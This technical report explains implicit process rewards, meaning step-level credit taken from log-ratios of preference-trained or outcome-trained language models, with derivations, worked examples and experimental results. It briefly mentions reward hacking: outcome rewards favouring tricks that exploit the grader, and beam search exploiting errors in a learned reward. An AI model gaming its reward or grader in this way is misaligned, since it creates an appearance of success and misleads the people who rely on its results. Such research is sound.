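# Implicit process rewards: step-level credit from models trained on outcomes or preferences

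## What are implicit process rewards, and what problem are they meant to solve?

An implicit process reward is a score for one step, or even one token, of a language model's answer, and it requires no step labels. It comes from comparing a model trained on preferences or on right and wrong answers with a fixed reference model, usually the checkpoint from which that training started. Each model gives a probability to the same piece of text, and the reward is a positive constant β times the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference model's. A step scores above zero if the trained model gives it a higher probability than the reference model does, and below zero if the probability is lower. Researchers use these scores to choose among candidate answers and as a signal in reinforcement learning, chiefly in mathematics but also for agents that act over many turns.

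A short example shows why someone might want a score for each step of a solution. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) includes an attempt by the small model Qwen2-7B-Instruct to find the integer n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. The model first recalls that the cosine repeats every 360°, then correctly subtracts 360 from 568 to get 208. In the third step, it applies the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ) and turns cos 208° into cos(−28°). The rule is false because the right-hand side needs a minus sign. The fourth step correctly replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, but the earlier error is already leading the solution toward 28 instead of the correct answer, 152.

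An outcome reward model (ORM) learns to score only complete answers, so it would ideally give this solution one low score. That score would be correct, but it would count against the two sound opening steps as much as against the false rule. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step separately, so a good one should rate the first two highly and give the third a lower score. It is less clear how it should score the fourth, which follows validly from a false line. Zheng and colleagues avoid this problem by asking only where the first error occurs. Newer work, such as *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026), keeps this convention by labeling prefixes (everything written up to a given point) and counting a prefix as faulty once it contains a mistake.

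### Writing an answer as a series of decisions

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act and rewarding the results. *From r to Q* (Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation in these terms. The state is the prefix, meaning the prompt plus every token so far. The action is the next token, which is added to the prefix to form the new state. The policy is the language model, which gives each possible next token a probability. A rollout is one complete answer sampled from the model. In the simplest case, the reward comes only at the end, and is 1 if the final answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

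The prefix value is the expected final reward when the model continues from a partial answer. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, this is the chance of ending correctly. The Q-value is the same expectation once the next token or step is also fixed. The advantage is the Q-value minus the prefix value, and it measures how much better an action is than the policy's average action in the same situation. If the model has a 70% chance of solving the cosine problem after its second step and a 10% chance after its third, the third step has an advantage of −0.6.

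These quantities depend on which model finishes the answer. A model that habitually rechecks its work might correct the bad identity, in which case the prefix value would hardly change even though the step is just as wrong. Papers also define process rewards differently. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, point out that some researchers define the reward of a step as its correctness and others as its Q-value. They themselves use the change in Q-value from one step to the next, a quantity called the advantage. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) uses the chance of final success given the steps so far.

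Credit assignment means deciding how much each token or step contributed to the final result, and it gets harder as answers get longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, puts single reasoning answers at about 500 to more than 30,000 tokens, and agent runs at 10 to over 100 turns. If an agent makes one bad tool call on its third turn and the task fails, a single final score penalises the dozens of sensible actions that followed just as heavily. The survey defines credit strictly as the difference in reward between the action taken and an alternative, when both start from the same state and everything afterwards runs under the same rules. By that definition, process reward model (PRM) scores and probability ratios are proxies until someone checks them against actual reruns.

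### The training methods in brief

Four reinforcement learning algorithms recur in this literature, which differ mainly in how they turn a final reward into credit for tokens. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath et al., 2024) derives all four in one notation.

- REINFORCE raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer in proportion to the answer's reward.
- RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts from each one's reward the average reward of the others.
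- PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) trains a second model, the critic, to estimate the prefix value at each token, so credit can vary within an answer. It also clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities, a device that *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) introduced to stop any single update from going too far.
- GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the critic. It subtracts the average reward of a group of answers and divides by the group's standard deviation.

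If only one of four answers is right, RLOO gives it an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer −0.33, while GRPO gives 1.73 and −0.58. Both methods assign the same advantage to every token in an answer. This is crude, but it works well enough to compete with methods that divide credit more finely. *Back to Basics* (2024) reports that plain REINFORCE beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate when training on human preferences, so a finer division of credit needs to be justified by better results.

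Many of these training runs also include a penalty for drifting from a reference model. For each answer, the algorithm subtracts β times the log-ratio between the current policy and the reference, which discourages outputs to which the reference model assigns almost no probability. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that many training setups for reasoning now switch the penalty off. The implicit process reward is the same expression, but it is added instead of subtracted and computed from a model that has already learned to tell better answers from worse.

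### Two ways to test a step scorer

In best-of-N, the older test, a generator writes N answers to each problem, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the experimenter checks how often the final answer is right. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare an ORM with a PRM at OpenAI. The PRM picked a correct solution for 78.2% of 500 problems sampled from MATH, a set of competition problems, and its lead over the ORM grew with N. A PRM needs a rule for combining its step scores into one number per answer. Lightman and colleagues multiplied the probabilities that each step was correct, while Yuan and colleagues took the lowest step reward.

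Best-of-N evaluation credits a scorer for choosing solutions with correct final answers, even if their steps contain errors. On hard problems, many solutions with correct answers do contain errors. Zheng and colleagues had experts read solutions from twelve open models from 2024. Among those with a correct final answer, the experts found a faulty step in 3.5% of solutions to grade-school problems, 18.8% on MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on the olympiad-level sets OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

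ProcessBench, the benchmark built from those readings, tests intermediate steps directly. For each of its 3,400 solutions, the scorer must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. The result is an F1 score, defined here as the harmonic mean of the scorer's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one. A scorer that approves everything gets 100% on the error-free solutions, 0% on the rest, and an F1 of zero.

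On this test, a PRM's predicted error is the first step that scores below a threshold. For a model that outputs probabilities, one half is a natural choice, and *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) uses it. For other scores, the threshold has to be chosen from data. Zheng and colleagues did this for two PRMs with unbounded scores, using the threshold that gave the best F1 on the grade-school subset. Log-ratios are also unbounded, so they require a similar choice.

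### Why step labels cost so much

A program can label an outcome in mathematics by comparing the final answer with the known one, but a person labelling steps by hand must read every step up to the first mistake. Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 judgements on 101,599 solutions for their PRM, and about 800,000 of those judgements remained after filtering. Labellers marked each step positive, negative or neutral. They had to agree with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 screening questions before the main phase.

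Harder problems require annotators with rarer expertise. The ProcessBench annotators knew mathematics at a doctoral level, but they still hesitated so often that the team gave them reference solutions. Three experts checked each solution, and up to two more checked it if they disagreed. The team discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three experts reached the same verdict within five readings.

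Math-Shepherd, a method from 2023, labels steps automatically by sampling instead of having people read them. It stops a solution after each step, has a model write several continuations from that point, and counts how many reach the right answer. Yuan and colleagues calculate that with ten steps and eight continuations each, one problem takes 80 rollouts, 80 times as many as an outcome reward model (ORM) needs.

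The resulting labels are also noisy. If one continuation in eight succeeds, a "hard" label marks the step as good and a "soft" label scores it 0.125. Yuan and colleagues argue that the hard version overrates steps and the soft version underrates them on difficult problems, where the sampling model rarely finds a solution even from a sound start. But the soft label is too low only if the step is judged by what a stronger solver could do with it. For the sampling model itself, the fraction is an unbiased estimate of the prefix value, though a rough one with eight samples. Zheng and colleagues raise the more basic objection that models often get right answers through wrong steps, so a high success rate does not show that the step was correct.

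### The proposal

Yuan and colleagues proposed a method that needs neither kind of step label. They train an ORM on complete answers labeled right or wrong, but define its score as β times the log-ratio of the whole answer instead of computing it with an added output layer, as an ordinary reward model does. A language model builds the probability of an answer token by token, so the answer's score is a sum of token scores, and a step's score is the sum over its own tokens. They argue that a model trained only on which answers are right therefore already contains an estimate of how much each step helped. Rafailov and colleagues had made a similar argument a few months earlier about models trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

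The arithmetic guarantees only that the step scores add up to the total. Outcome labels constrain only that total, and many different sets of step scores can produce it. The claim that each score gives its step the right credit therefore needs separate argument and evidence.

Papers use the term "implicit PRM" differently. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) apply it to any method that doesn't need step labels, including ones that guess labels from the outcome or have a model grade its own reasoning. Many recent methods fit that broad definition but don't use log-ratios. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* uses outcome labels to train a classifier that estimates whether a prefix already contains an error. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) uses another method, and *Credit Assignment Has Been Addressed via Decision Models* (2026) gets step credit for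 agents from a general-purpose model without extra training. This report follows Yuan and colleagues in using "implicit PRM" only for an outcome reward model whose score is the log-ratio of the answer.

### Two reasons for wanting process rewards

One reason Lightman and colleagues gave for supervising steps is that it provides a better training signal. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so learning where an attempt failed is much more informative than learning only that it failed. To test this, they used a large PRM in place of human labellers and trained smaller reward models on the same solutions, with either step labels or whole-answer labels. The models trained on step labels did better at every quantity of data. However, the experiment only tested choosing among finished answers, and the team did not train the generator by reinforcement learning. An earlier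 comparison on grade-school mathematics had found that the two kinds of supervision gave about the same final accuracy, which Lightman and colleagues attributed to its smaller amount of step feedback.

The other reason for rewarding each step is safety. A reward for each step can favour reasoning that people have reviewed and approved, whereas a reward for the result favours whatever produces it, including tricks that exploit the grader. This benefit depends on who or what labels the steps. Continuation sampling doesn't use human approval, since its labels record only how often a model succeeds from a given point, and implicit rewards involve no human judgement of steps either.

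The same finding can therefore matter a lot for one purpose and little for the other. If implicit rewards make training faster or pick more correct answers, they have served the first purpose, even if nobody can say what an individual score means. The second purpose requires the score to drop where the reasoning fails, even in a solution whose final answer is right.

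## Why can a ratio of two models' probabilities be read as a step reward?

Step scores can add up to the right total and still divide it badly among the steps, so justifying log-ratios as step rewards takes more than showing that they sum correctly. Two derivations address how the total is divided. Rafailov and colleagues start from a reward and consider the model that would maximize it while being penalized for straying from a reference model. For that ideal model, a token's log-ratio equals the token's own reward plus the change it makes in expected future reward, net of the penalty. Yuan and colleagues start from any two existing models and show that their log-ratio on a prefix is always a kind of average over the ways the answer could continue. This result needs much weaker assumptions, but it also guarantees much less about whether a step is correct.

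### The model that maximises a penalised reward

Let R(x, y) be the reward for answer y to prompt x. A policy that maximised R and nothing else would end up writing only the highest-scoring answer. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that this collapse would happen even with a flawless reward. The usual remedy is a penalty for drifting from the reference model π_ref, which changes the goal to

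maximise E_π[R(x, y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here E_π is the average over answers sampled from the policy π. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π/π_ref) over those answers. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and positive otherwise, so β controls how strongly the objective penalizes π for differing from π_ref.

This problem has an exact solution, on which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), the paper that introduced DPO, builds its method:

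π∗(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy π∗ takes the reference model's probability for each answer and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the reward. Dividing by Z(x), the average of exp(R/β) over the reference model's answers, makes the probabilities sum to one again. Zhang (2026), in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*, proves this in one line. For any policy π at all, the penalised objective works out to

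β log Z(x) − β KL(π ‖ π∗).

Only the KL term depends on π, and it vanishes exactly when π is π∗, so no other policy can do better. Taking logarithms of the solution and rearranging gives

R(x, y) = β log [π∗(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Anyone with both models can therefore compute the reward that produced π∗, up to the additive term β log Z(x), which is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

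### The same argument for a single token

Now let s be a prefix, a the next token, s′ the prefix with that token added, and r(s, a) whatever reward the token earns on the spot. Write V∗(s) for the most that any policy can expect to collect from s onward, counting future rewards minus future penalties. Choosing the next token is then a small copy of the problem above, in which r(s, a) + V∗(s′) plays the part of the reward. The solution has the same shape:

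π∗(a|s) = π_ref(a|s) · exp([r(s, a) + V∗(s′) − V∗(s)]/β).

V∗(s) does the job that β log Z(x) did before. It equals β times the log of the average of exp([r(s, a) + V∗(s′)]/β) over the reference model's next tokens. An equation of this kind, which ties the value of one state to the values of the states that can follow it, is a Bellman equation. Taking logarithms of the solution gives the identity that Rafailov and colleagues derived:

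β log [π∗(a|s)/π_ref(a|s)] = r(s, a) + V∗(s′) − V∗(s).

The left side is the implicit process reward. The right side is an advantage, since it measures what the token contributes beyond the value already expected from the prefix. If the only reward comes at the end of the answer, r is zero for every earlier token and the credit is just the change in V∗. Rafailov and colleagues observe that such differences are a form of potential-based shaping, which adjusts rewards without changing the best policy. The derivation assumes that a token leads to one definite next prefix, which holds for plain text but can fail when a tool returns random results.

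V∗ is closely related to the prefix value, which measures how well a given policy does from the current point onward. V∗ instead assumes that the optimal policy takes over, and it subtracts a penalty for that policy's departures from the reference model.

### A two-token example

Suppose an answer has two tokens, each A or B, and the reference model gives A and B equal probability at each position. The correct answer, AA, has reward 1, the other three answers have reward 0, and β is 1. Then Z is the average of e, 1, 1 and 1, which is 1.430, and its logarithm is 0.357.

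| Answer | Reward | Reference probability | Optimal probability | Credit, first token | Credit, second token | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 1 | 0.25 | 0.475 | +0.263 | +0.380 | +0.643 |
| AB | 0 | 0.25 | 0.175 | +0.263 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| BA | 0 | 0.25 | 0.175 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |
| BB | 0 | 0.25 | 0.175 | −0.357 | 0 | −0.357 |

The optimal policy writes A first with probability 0.475 + 0.175 = 0.650, so the credit for an opening A is log(0.650/0.5) = 0.263. It then writes a second A with probability 0.475/0.650 = 0.731, for a credit of log(0.731/0.5) = 0.380. The credits for AA add up to 0.643, which is its reward, 1, minus log Z, as the formula requires. Differences in V∗ give the same credits. V∗ is 0.357 at the prompt, 0.620 after an A and 0 after a B, so the credit for an opening A is 0.620 − 0.357 = 0.263.

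AB and BA are equally wrong and have the same total credit, but AB loses everything at its second token and BA at its first. BA's second token scores exactly zero because no token in that position could make the answer correct. The calculation used no reward for a first token.

Many sets of step scores could produce the totals in the last column, but the method arrives at one of them because answers share prefixes. A model's probability of opening with A must equal its probability of AA plus its probability of AB, so the totals for all possible answers together determine the score of every prefix. A real training set contains only a tiny share of the possible answers, so several ways of dividing credit among the steps may fit it equally well.

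### How the unknown values cancel in DPO

DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt x, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected one y_l, without access to their rewards R. It assumes the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring y_w is σ(R(x, y_w) − R(x, y_l)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) converts the difference in reward into a number between 0 and 1.

To write this probability in terms of log-ratios, add up the token identity along one answer. Every intermediate value V∗ appears once with a plus sign, as the next prefix, and once with a minus sign, as the current one. What remains is the answer's total reward minus V∗ at the prompt, which is β log Z(x). That last value is impossible to compute in practice, because it averages over every answer the reference model could give. But both answers have the same prompt, so it drops out when one total is subtracted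 from the other. DPO can therefore put a trainable model π_θ in place of π∗ and minimise

L = −E log σ( β log [π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] ),

where E is the average over the pairs in the data. If training starts from the reference model, all log-ratios begin at zero and the loss on each pair is log 2, or 0.693. In the two-token example, the totals for AA and AB differ by 0.643 + 0.357 = 1, the true difference in reward, and the model predicts that people will prefer AA 73.1% of the time.

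Rafailov and colleagues prove that for any reward function, some policy's log-ratios reproduce the same preferences, so restricting rewards to log-ratios does not limit which preferences can be represented in this setting. They also show that every language model is the optimal policy for some reward. A log-ratio taken from any checkpoint is therefore a valid advantage for some reward function. In their account, how close that function is to the true reward depends on the training data.

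### An identity that needs no optimal policy

Yuan and colleagues do without the assumption that training has found the optimum. Given any trained model π_θ, they define the reward of a complete answer as r_θ(y) = β log [π_θ(y)/π_ref(y)]. Let q(prefix) be the same expression summed only over the tokens of a prefix. Their Proposition 3.1 states that

q(prefix) = β log E_ref[ exp(r_θ(y)/β) | prefix ],

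where the average runs over the complete answers that the reference model would write if it continued from the prefix. Yuan and colleagues prove it by induction, working backwards from the last token. A direct proof takes three lines:

1. By definition, exp(r_θ(y)/β) is the probability ratio of the whole answer, which is the prefix's ratio times the continuation's ratio.
2. Averaged over the reference model's continuations, the continuation's ratio is 1, because each term is π_ref × (π_θ/π_ref) = π_θ, and the probabilities π_θ sum to 1.
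3. The average therefore equals the prefix's ratio, and β times its logarithm is q(prefix).

In the example, AA and AB both open with A, and their probability ratios are 1.901 and 0.700. Their average is 1.300, and its logarithm is 0.263, as before.

Those three lines don't refer to correctness, preferences or training. The proof needs only that answers have a maximum length and that the reference model gives some probability to everything the trained model might write. The identity therefore holds for any two language models that meet these conditions, including useless pairs. For example, a trained model might open with B nine times in ten and then choose the second letter with equal probability. Its score for an opening B is log(0.9/0.5) = +0.588, and its score for the correct answer AA is log(0.05/0.25) = −1.609. Proposition 3.1 holds exactly here, even though the scores favor opening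 with B over the correct answer.

Yuan and colleagues say that a model trained with this reward can implicitly learn a Q function, which is true as long as the Q function is for r_θ, the model's own reward. Information about correctness has to come from the training loss. The reinforcement learning method *EP-GRPO* (2026) extends GRPO by scoring each token with the log-ratio between the current policy and a reference model, and cites the identity in calling this "a principled, self-supervised process signal". But a positive log-ratio shows only that the policy gives that token a higher probability than the reference does. The method makes up for this by taking the direction of the credit from the outcome of the whole answer.

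### What training has to achieve

Zhang sets out the conditions under which the log-ratio recovers the intended reward. The soft value of a prefix is F(s) = β log E_ref[exp(R/β) | s], which is Yuan and colleagues' formula with the real reward R in place of r_θ. If training covers every feasible answer, the model can represent π∗ and the loss reaches zero, then each token's log-ratio equals F(next prefix) − F(this prefix). Zhang adds that the theorem describes an exact fit and that a policy partway through training need not satisfy the Bellman equation. This is compatible with Proposition 3.1, because a partly trained model's log-ratios always agree with its own r_θ, even though r_θ may not yet match R.

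Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Privileged Likelihood is not Automatically Value*, derive the same sum for a complete answer. They similarly stress that the resulting values are for whatever reward the scoring model optimises, which may differ from success at the task.

Even with an exact fit, the summed log-ratio doesn't measure how difficult the prompt is. It is zero by definition before the first token, so the average that Proposition 3.1 describes is also zero there for every prompt. As Zhang explains, log-ratios represent differences between values, and recovering the values themselves requires a separate baseline. Answers to the same problem can still be compared, but a score of +0.6 on two different problems need not indicate the same chance of being right.

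The credits also depend on the training objective. Zhang contrasts π∗ with a policy that raises each token's probability according to its ordinary advantage, computed by having the old policy finish the answer. In the two-token example, opening with A raises the reference model's chance of success from 25% to 50%, an advantage of 0.25. A policy built on these advantages opens with A 62.2% of the time, compared with 65.0% for π∗, which gives A a log-ratio of 0.219. The totals for the wrong answers now differ, with −0.401 for AB and −0.281 for BA, although both receive zero reward. Reinforcement learning updates often use ordinary advantages, so the log-ratios of a policy trained that way may not reproduce the outcome reward even if every update is perfect.

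### A soft average instead of an expectation

q is a soft average of the outcome reward, although Yuan and colleagues call it an "exact expectation". The formula takes exponentials before averaging and a logarithm afterwards, which gives high-reward continuations more weight than a plain average would. For example, after an opening A, the two possible answers have r_θ of 0.643 and −0.357. Their plain average is 0.143, while their soft average is 0.263.

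*Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model* (2024), which uses a similar formula, calls this "soft-optimistic" when a weak initial model writes the continuations. It also describes a "soft-pessimistic" version, in which an optimal policy writes them. For π∗, the two versions give the same number. Averaging over the reference model's continuations with extra weight on high rewards gives the same result as averaging over the optimal policy's with extra weight on low rewards. The soft value therefore always lies between the two models' average rewards. After an opening A, the reference model succeeds 50% of the time and the optimal policy 73.1%, while the soft value is 0.620. At the prompt, the success rates are 25% and 47.5%, and the soft value is 0.357. So even under ideal conditions, the soft value is not either model's chance of success.

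The soft average also changes what zero means. An ordinary advantage averages zero over tokens sampled from the policy. Log-ratios average below zero over tokens from the reference model and above zero over tokens from the trained model, in each case by β times a KL divergence. In the example, the first token's log-ratio averages −0.047 if the reference model writes the token and +0.046 if the optimal policy does. Zero is therefore not a natural boundary between good and bad steps, which is one reason an error test such as ProcessBench needs a threshold chosen from data.

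### Does the soft average beat sampled step labels?

Proposition 3.2 of Yuan and colleagues places q between two simpler quantities:

average of r_θ over continuations ≤ q(prefix) ≤ maximum of r_θ over continuations.

The lower bound follows from Jensen's inequality, since the logarithm of an average of exponentials is at least the average of the exponents. The upper bound holds because an average cannot exceed its largest term. For a fixed reward function, q approaches the plain average as β goes to infinity and the maximum as β goes to zero.

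The table below shows this for the two-token example, with the reward fixed at 1 or 0 and the optimal policy recomputed for each β. Yuan and colleagues used β = 0.05 in their experiments.

| β | V∗ after an opening A | First A | Second A | B after A | First B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.512 | +0.253 | +0.488 | −0.512 | −0.260 |
| 1 | 0.620 | +0.263 | +0.380 | −0.620 | −0.357 |
| 0.05 | 0.965 | +0.035 | +0.035 | −0.965 | −0.931 |

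At β = 10, the credits are close to the reference model's ordinary advantages of 0.25, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.25. At β = 0.05, V∗ almost equals the best result still possible, so tokens that keep success possible get almost no credit, while a token that rules it out gets nearly −1. At this β, a step that cut the chance of success from 50% to 5% would get only about −0.12.

Changing β after training has none of these effects, because it scales r_θ and q by the same factor and so leaves q at the same relative position between the average and the maximum. The limits in Proposition 3.2 apply across models trained separately for each β.

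Yuan and colleagues take the bounds as a sign that implicit rewards are more accurate than sampled step labels. They consider hard labels, which correspond to the maximum, too generous, and soft labels, which correspond to the average, too harsh. A score between the two could avoid both errors.

All three quantities in the proposition are computed from r_θ, so if r_θ is wrong, the average, the soft average and the maximum can all be wrong together. Yuan and colleagues define the two sampled estimates as if the trained reward model had scored the continuations, whereas Math-Shepherd compares each continuation with the known answer. The model that habitually opens with B gives both answers beginning with B a reward of 0.588. The average, the soft average and the maximum for an opening B are therefore all 0.588, even though that token makes success impossible.

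Suppose instead that r_θ ranks answers perfectly. The soft value lies between the plain average and the maximum, so it is never further from the truth than the worse of the two, but it can easily be further than the better one. If we want to know how often the reference model would succeed after opening A, the correct value is 0.5. The plain average gives exactly 0.5, while the soft value gives 0.620 and the maximum gives 1.

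A better argument for the implicit reward is that sampling is noisy. With eight continuations and a true success rate of 0.5, the observed share of successes has a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is larger than the soft value's error of 0.12. A trained model avoids this sampling noise when it scores a step, but it has learning errors, which Proposition 3.2 does not bound.

Yuan and colleagues also cite *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, which they say shows that the soft average beats both kinds of sampled label at best-of-N. But that paper estimates its rewards from sampled continuations, so it supports soft averaging as a way to combine outcomes but doesn't show whether a log-ratio trained on complete answers gives the same value.

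### Reading the ratio as a change in the chance of success

Bayes' rule makes the log-ratio more intuitive. Korbak and colleagues treat the reference model as a prior belief about what text to write, exp(R/β) as the evidence and π∗ as the updated belief. The evidence can also be a yes or no, as in their example of a dialogue system that must never curse, where every text containing a curse is removed and the probabilities of the rest are scaled up. If the condition is a correct final answer, the same operation produces the reference model conditioned on success, which never writes a wrong answer and keeps the relative probabilities of the correct ones.

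For a trained model that matched this description exactly, Bayes' rule would give

π_θ(prefix)/π_ref(prefix) = P(prefix | correct)/P(prefix) = P(correct | prefix)/P(correct).

The log-ratio of a prefix is then log [P(correct | prefix)/P(correct)], the log of the factor by which the prefix multiplies the reference model's chance of success. *OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses the single-token version, which compares the chance just after the token with the chance just before it. In the two-token example, the chance goes from 25% to 50% to 100% along AA, so each A scores log 2, or 0.693. B scores minus infinity in either position. The bottom row of the β table is a softened form of this, and its +0.035 is 0.05 × 0.693.

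Under this reading, the score measures proportional changes in the chance of success. A step that lowers the chance from 70% to 10%, like the false identity in the cosine problem, scores −1.95. A step that lowers it from 7% to 1% gets the same score, although its advantage is −0.06 instead of −0.6. Log-ratios can therefore be large even where success is already unlikely and a step changes its probability by only a few percentage points.

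If the success-conditioned model is compared with a failure-conditioned one instead of the plain reference, the log-ratio is the change in the log-odds of success. Li and colleagues add up these changes token by token, convert each running total into a probability, and use the differences between successive probabilities as ordinary advantages. Since neither conditional model is available, they approximate the success-conditioned one by showing a model the correct answer, and the failure-conditioned one by using the same model without the answer. The second approximation is rough, because a model without the answer produces a mixture of successes and failures. For an opening A in the two-token example, the ratio to the plain model is 2, so their update would raise the estimated chance of success from 25% to 40%, when the correct value is 50%. Training with this imperfect ratio still beat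 GRPO and other baselines by up to 5.2 points on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition.

The ratio can also be useless as a step reward. Nguyen and colleagues tested a score that compares the probability a model gives an answer after a helpful explanation with the probability it gives after a plausible but incorrect one. They note that the Bayes reading applies only if the two contexts act as true success and failure conditions, and free-form text need not. If the contexts did act this way, the summed score would separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly. With gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME, the score ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. Five ways of training on the score reached 24.2% to 33.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for GRPO with the outcome alone. On biology questions, where Qwen3-8B was given the correct answer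 itself, the score ranked correct answers higher 81.3% to 92.4% of the time, and training on it improved results on held-out questions. Nguyen and colleagues recommend checking how well the score ranks answers before treating a difference in likelihood as credit.

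## How are step rewards taken from preference-trained models?

In theory, the log-ratios of a perfectly trained DPO model are token-level advantages. Real training uses a limited set of answer pairs and never reaches the optimum, so in 2024 Rafailov and colleagues looked at the token scores of Pythia 2.8B, a small open model they had trained with DPO on people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

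Their main example is a post by someone who named a salary range of 38k to 45k in a job interview and was offered 38k. The researchers falsified two details in a correct summary of the post, changing the offer to 250k and the entry-level position to a management position. They then coloured each token by its log-ratio. Both false details stood out, while the scores of the other tokens hardly changed. The second was still visible even though it came after the first.

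One example can't show much, and Rafailov and colleagues call the test qualitative and ask for a larger study. They planted the errors, and colouring one text doesn't measure how often the model misses errors or raises false alarms. An offer of 250k is also surprising after a request for at most 45k. A useful control would be a detail that is just as surprising but true, since a model that had only learned to avoid surprises would flag that too.

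Rafailov and colleagues also used the DPO model to search for better summaries. An optimal policy gives the highest probability to the continuation with the most reward and expected future value, provided that β times the reference model's log-probability counts as part of the reward. Beam search, which keeps the few most probable partial answers at each step, should therefore act as a search for reward. The win rate was how often GPT-4 chose the model's summary over the one people had preferred. On 256 test posts, keeping five partial answers instead of one raised it by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became far longer and the win rate fell, although GPT-4 tends to favour long answers. Rafailov and colleagues take this as a sign that the search was exploiting errors in the learned reward. The gain at five fits their theory, but beam search uses only the model's probabilities and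 can also help models that were never trained on preferences.

### Reinforced Token Optimization

In the usual way of running PPO on human preferences, a reward model scores the whole answer and the last token receives that score. Every other token gets only the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Zhong, Shan and colleagues (2024), in *DPO Meets PPO*, fill the empty positions with log-ratios from a DPO model. Their method, Reinforced Token Optimization (RTO), works as follows:

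1. Take a fine-tuned model as the reference, π_ref. Train a copy of it with DPO on preference pairs, and freeze the result, π_dpo.
2. Start the policy π from π_ref as well, and sample an answer y to each prompt x in a batch.
3. For each sampled token, compute the log-ratio between π_dpo and π_ref, and subtract the drift penalty.
4. At the last token, add the score R(x, y) from a separate reward model.
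5. Update the policy with PPO, and return to sampling.

The reward for token y_h, given the prefix s_h, is

r_h = β₁ log [π_dpo(y_h|s_h)/π_ref(y_h|s_h)] − β₂ log [π(y_h|s_h)/π_ref(y_h|s_h)],

plus β₃R(x, y) if y_h is the last token. Zhong and colleagues set β₁ to 0.05, β₂ to 0.01 and β₃ to 1. They include R because it keeps answers from becoming extremely long or short.

The optimal policy without R shows why R is useful. That policy is proportional to π_ref × (π_dpo/π_ref)^(β₁/β₂). If β₁ and β₂ were equal, it would be the DPO model itself, so PPO could at best reproduce that model. With the chosen values, the exponent β₁/β₂ is 5. An answer whose probability DPO had doubled would have its reference probability multiplied by 32 before normalisation, and any mistaken preference in the DPO model would also be amplified.

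The main experiment used Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, a dataset of rated answers to general requests. Both benchmarks in the table use a strong language model to judge whether an answer beats one from a fixed baseline model. The table shows win rates in percent, corrected for length on AlpacaEval 2 and for style on Arena-Hard.

| Method | Timing of the DPO reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
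| Starting model | none | 13.2 | 9.2 |
| DPO | none | 17.4 | 13.2 |
| PPO | none | 19.5 | 16.2 |
| RTO | every token | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Semi-RTO | end of each sentence | 23.8 | 19.0 |
| DDPO | last token only | 21.1 | 13.1 |
| RS-PPO | every token, with the sum subtracted at the end | 27.5 | 19.2 |

RTO beat PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 on Arena-Hard. On AlpacaEval 2, its lead over the best method without reinforcement learning was smaller than its lead over PPO. That method was SimPO, a variant of DPO that needs no reference model, which scored 25.5. The RTO and PPO runs differed in reward model size as well as token rewards, with 1 billion parameters for RTO and 8 billion for PPO.

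The last three rows give a better-controlled comparison. DDPO gives each answer the same total reward as RTO but delivers all of it at the last token, and does much worse. RS-PPO adds the DPO rewards at every token and subtracts their sum at the end, so an answer's total, apart from the drift penalty, comes from the separate reward model alone. It performs about as well as RTO. The DPO model therefore helped mainly by moving reward to earlier tokens, and its score for the whole answer added little.

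A smaller test on Reddit summaries is less convincing because PPO was a weak baseline. RTO won 67% of 100 comparisons with PPO, but PPO won only 41% of its comparisons with the model it started from.

### Why token rewards might need fewer samples

Zhong and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for token rewards. Suppose there are A possible tokens and every answer has H of them, which makes A^H possible answers. A learner that gets only one score for each answer it tries has to try all of them to be sure of finding the best. If it gets a score for every token instead, it can see where a bad answer went wrong and rule out every other answer that begins the same way.

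The proof uses a strong model's log-probabilities as the rewards. It assumes that this model gives at least one answer a probability of A^(−ξ) or more, where ξ is much smaller than H. Once a prefix's probability falls below that level, no continuation of it can be the best answer. Zhong and colleagues conclude that A^min(ξ+1, H) trials are enough. In their example, where A = 2, H = 3 and ξ = 1, this is four trials instead of eight.

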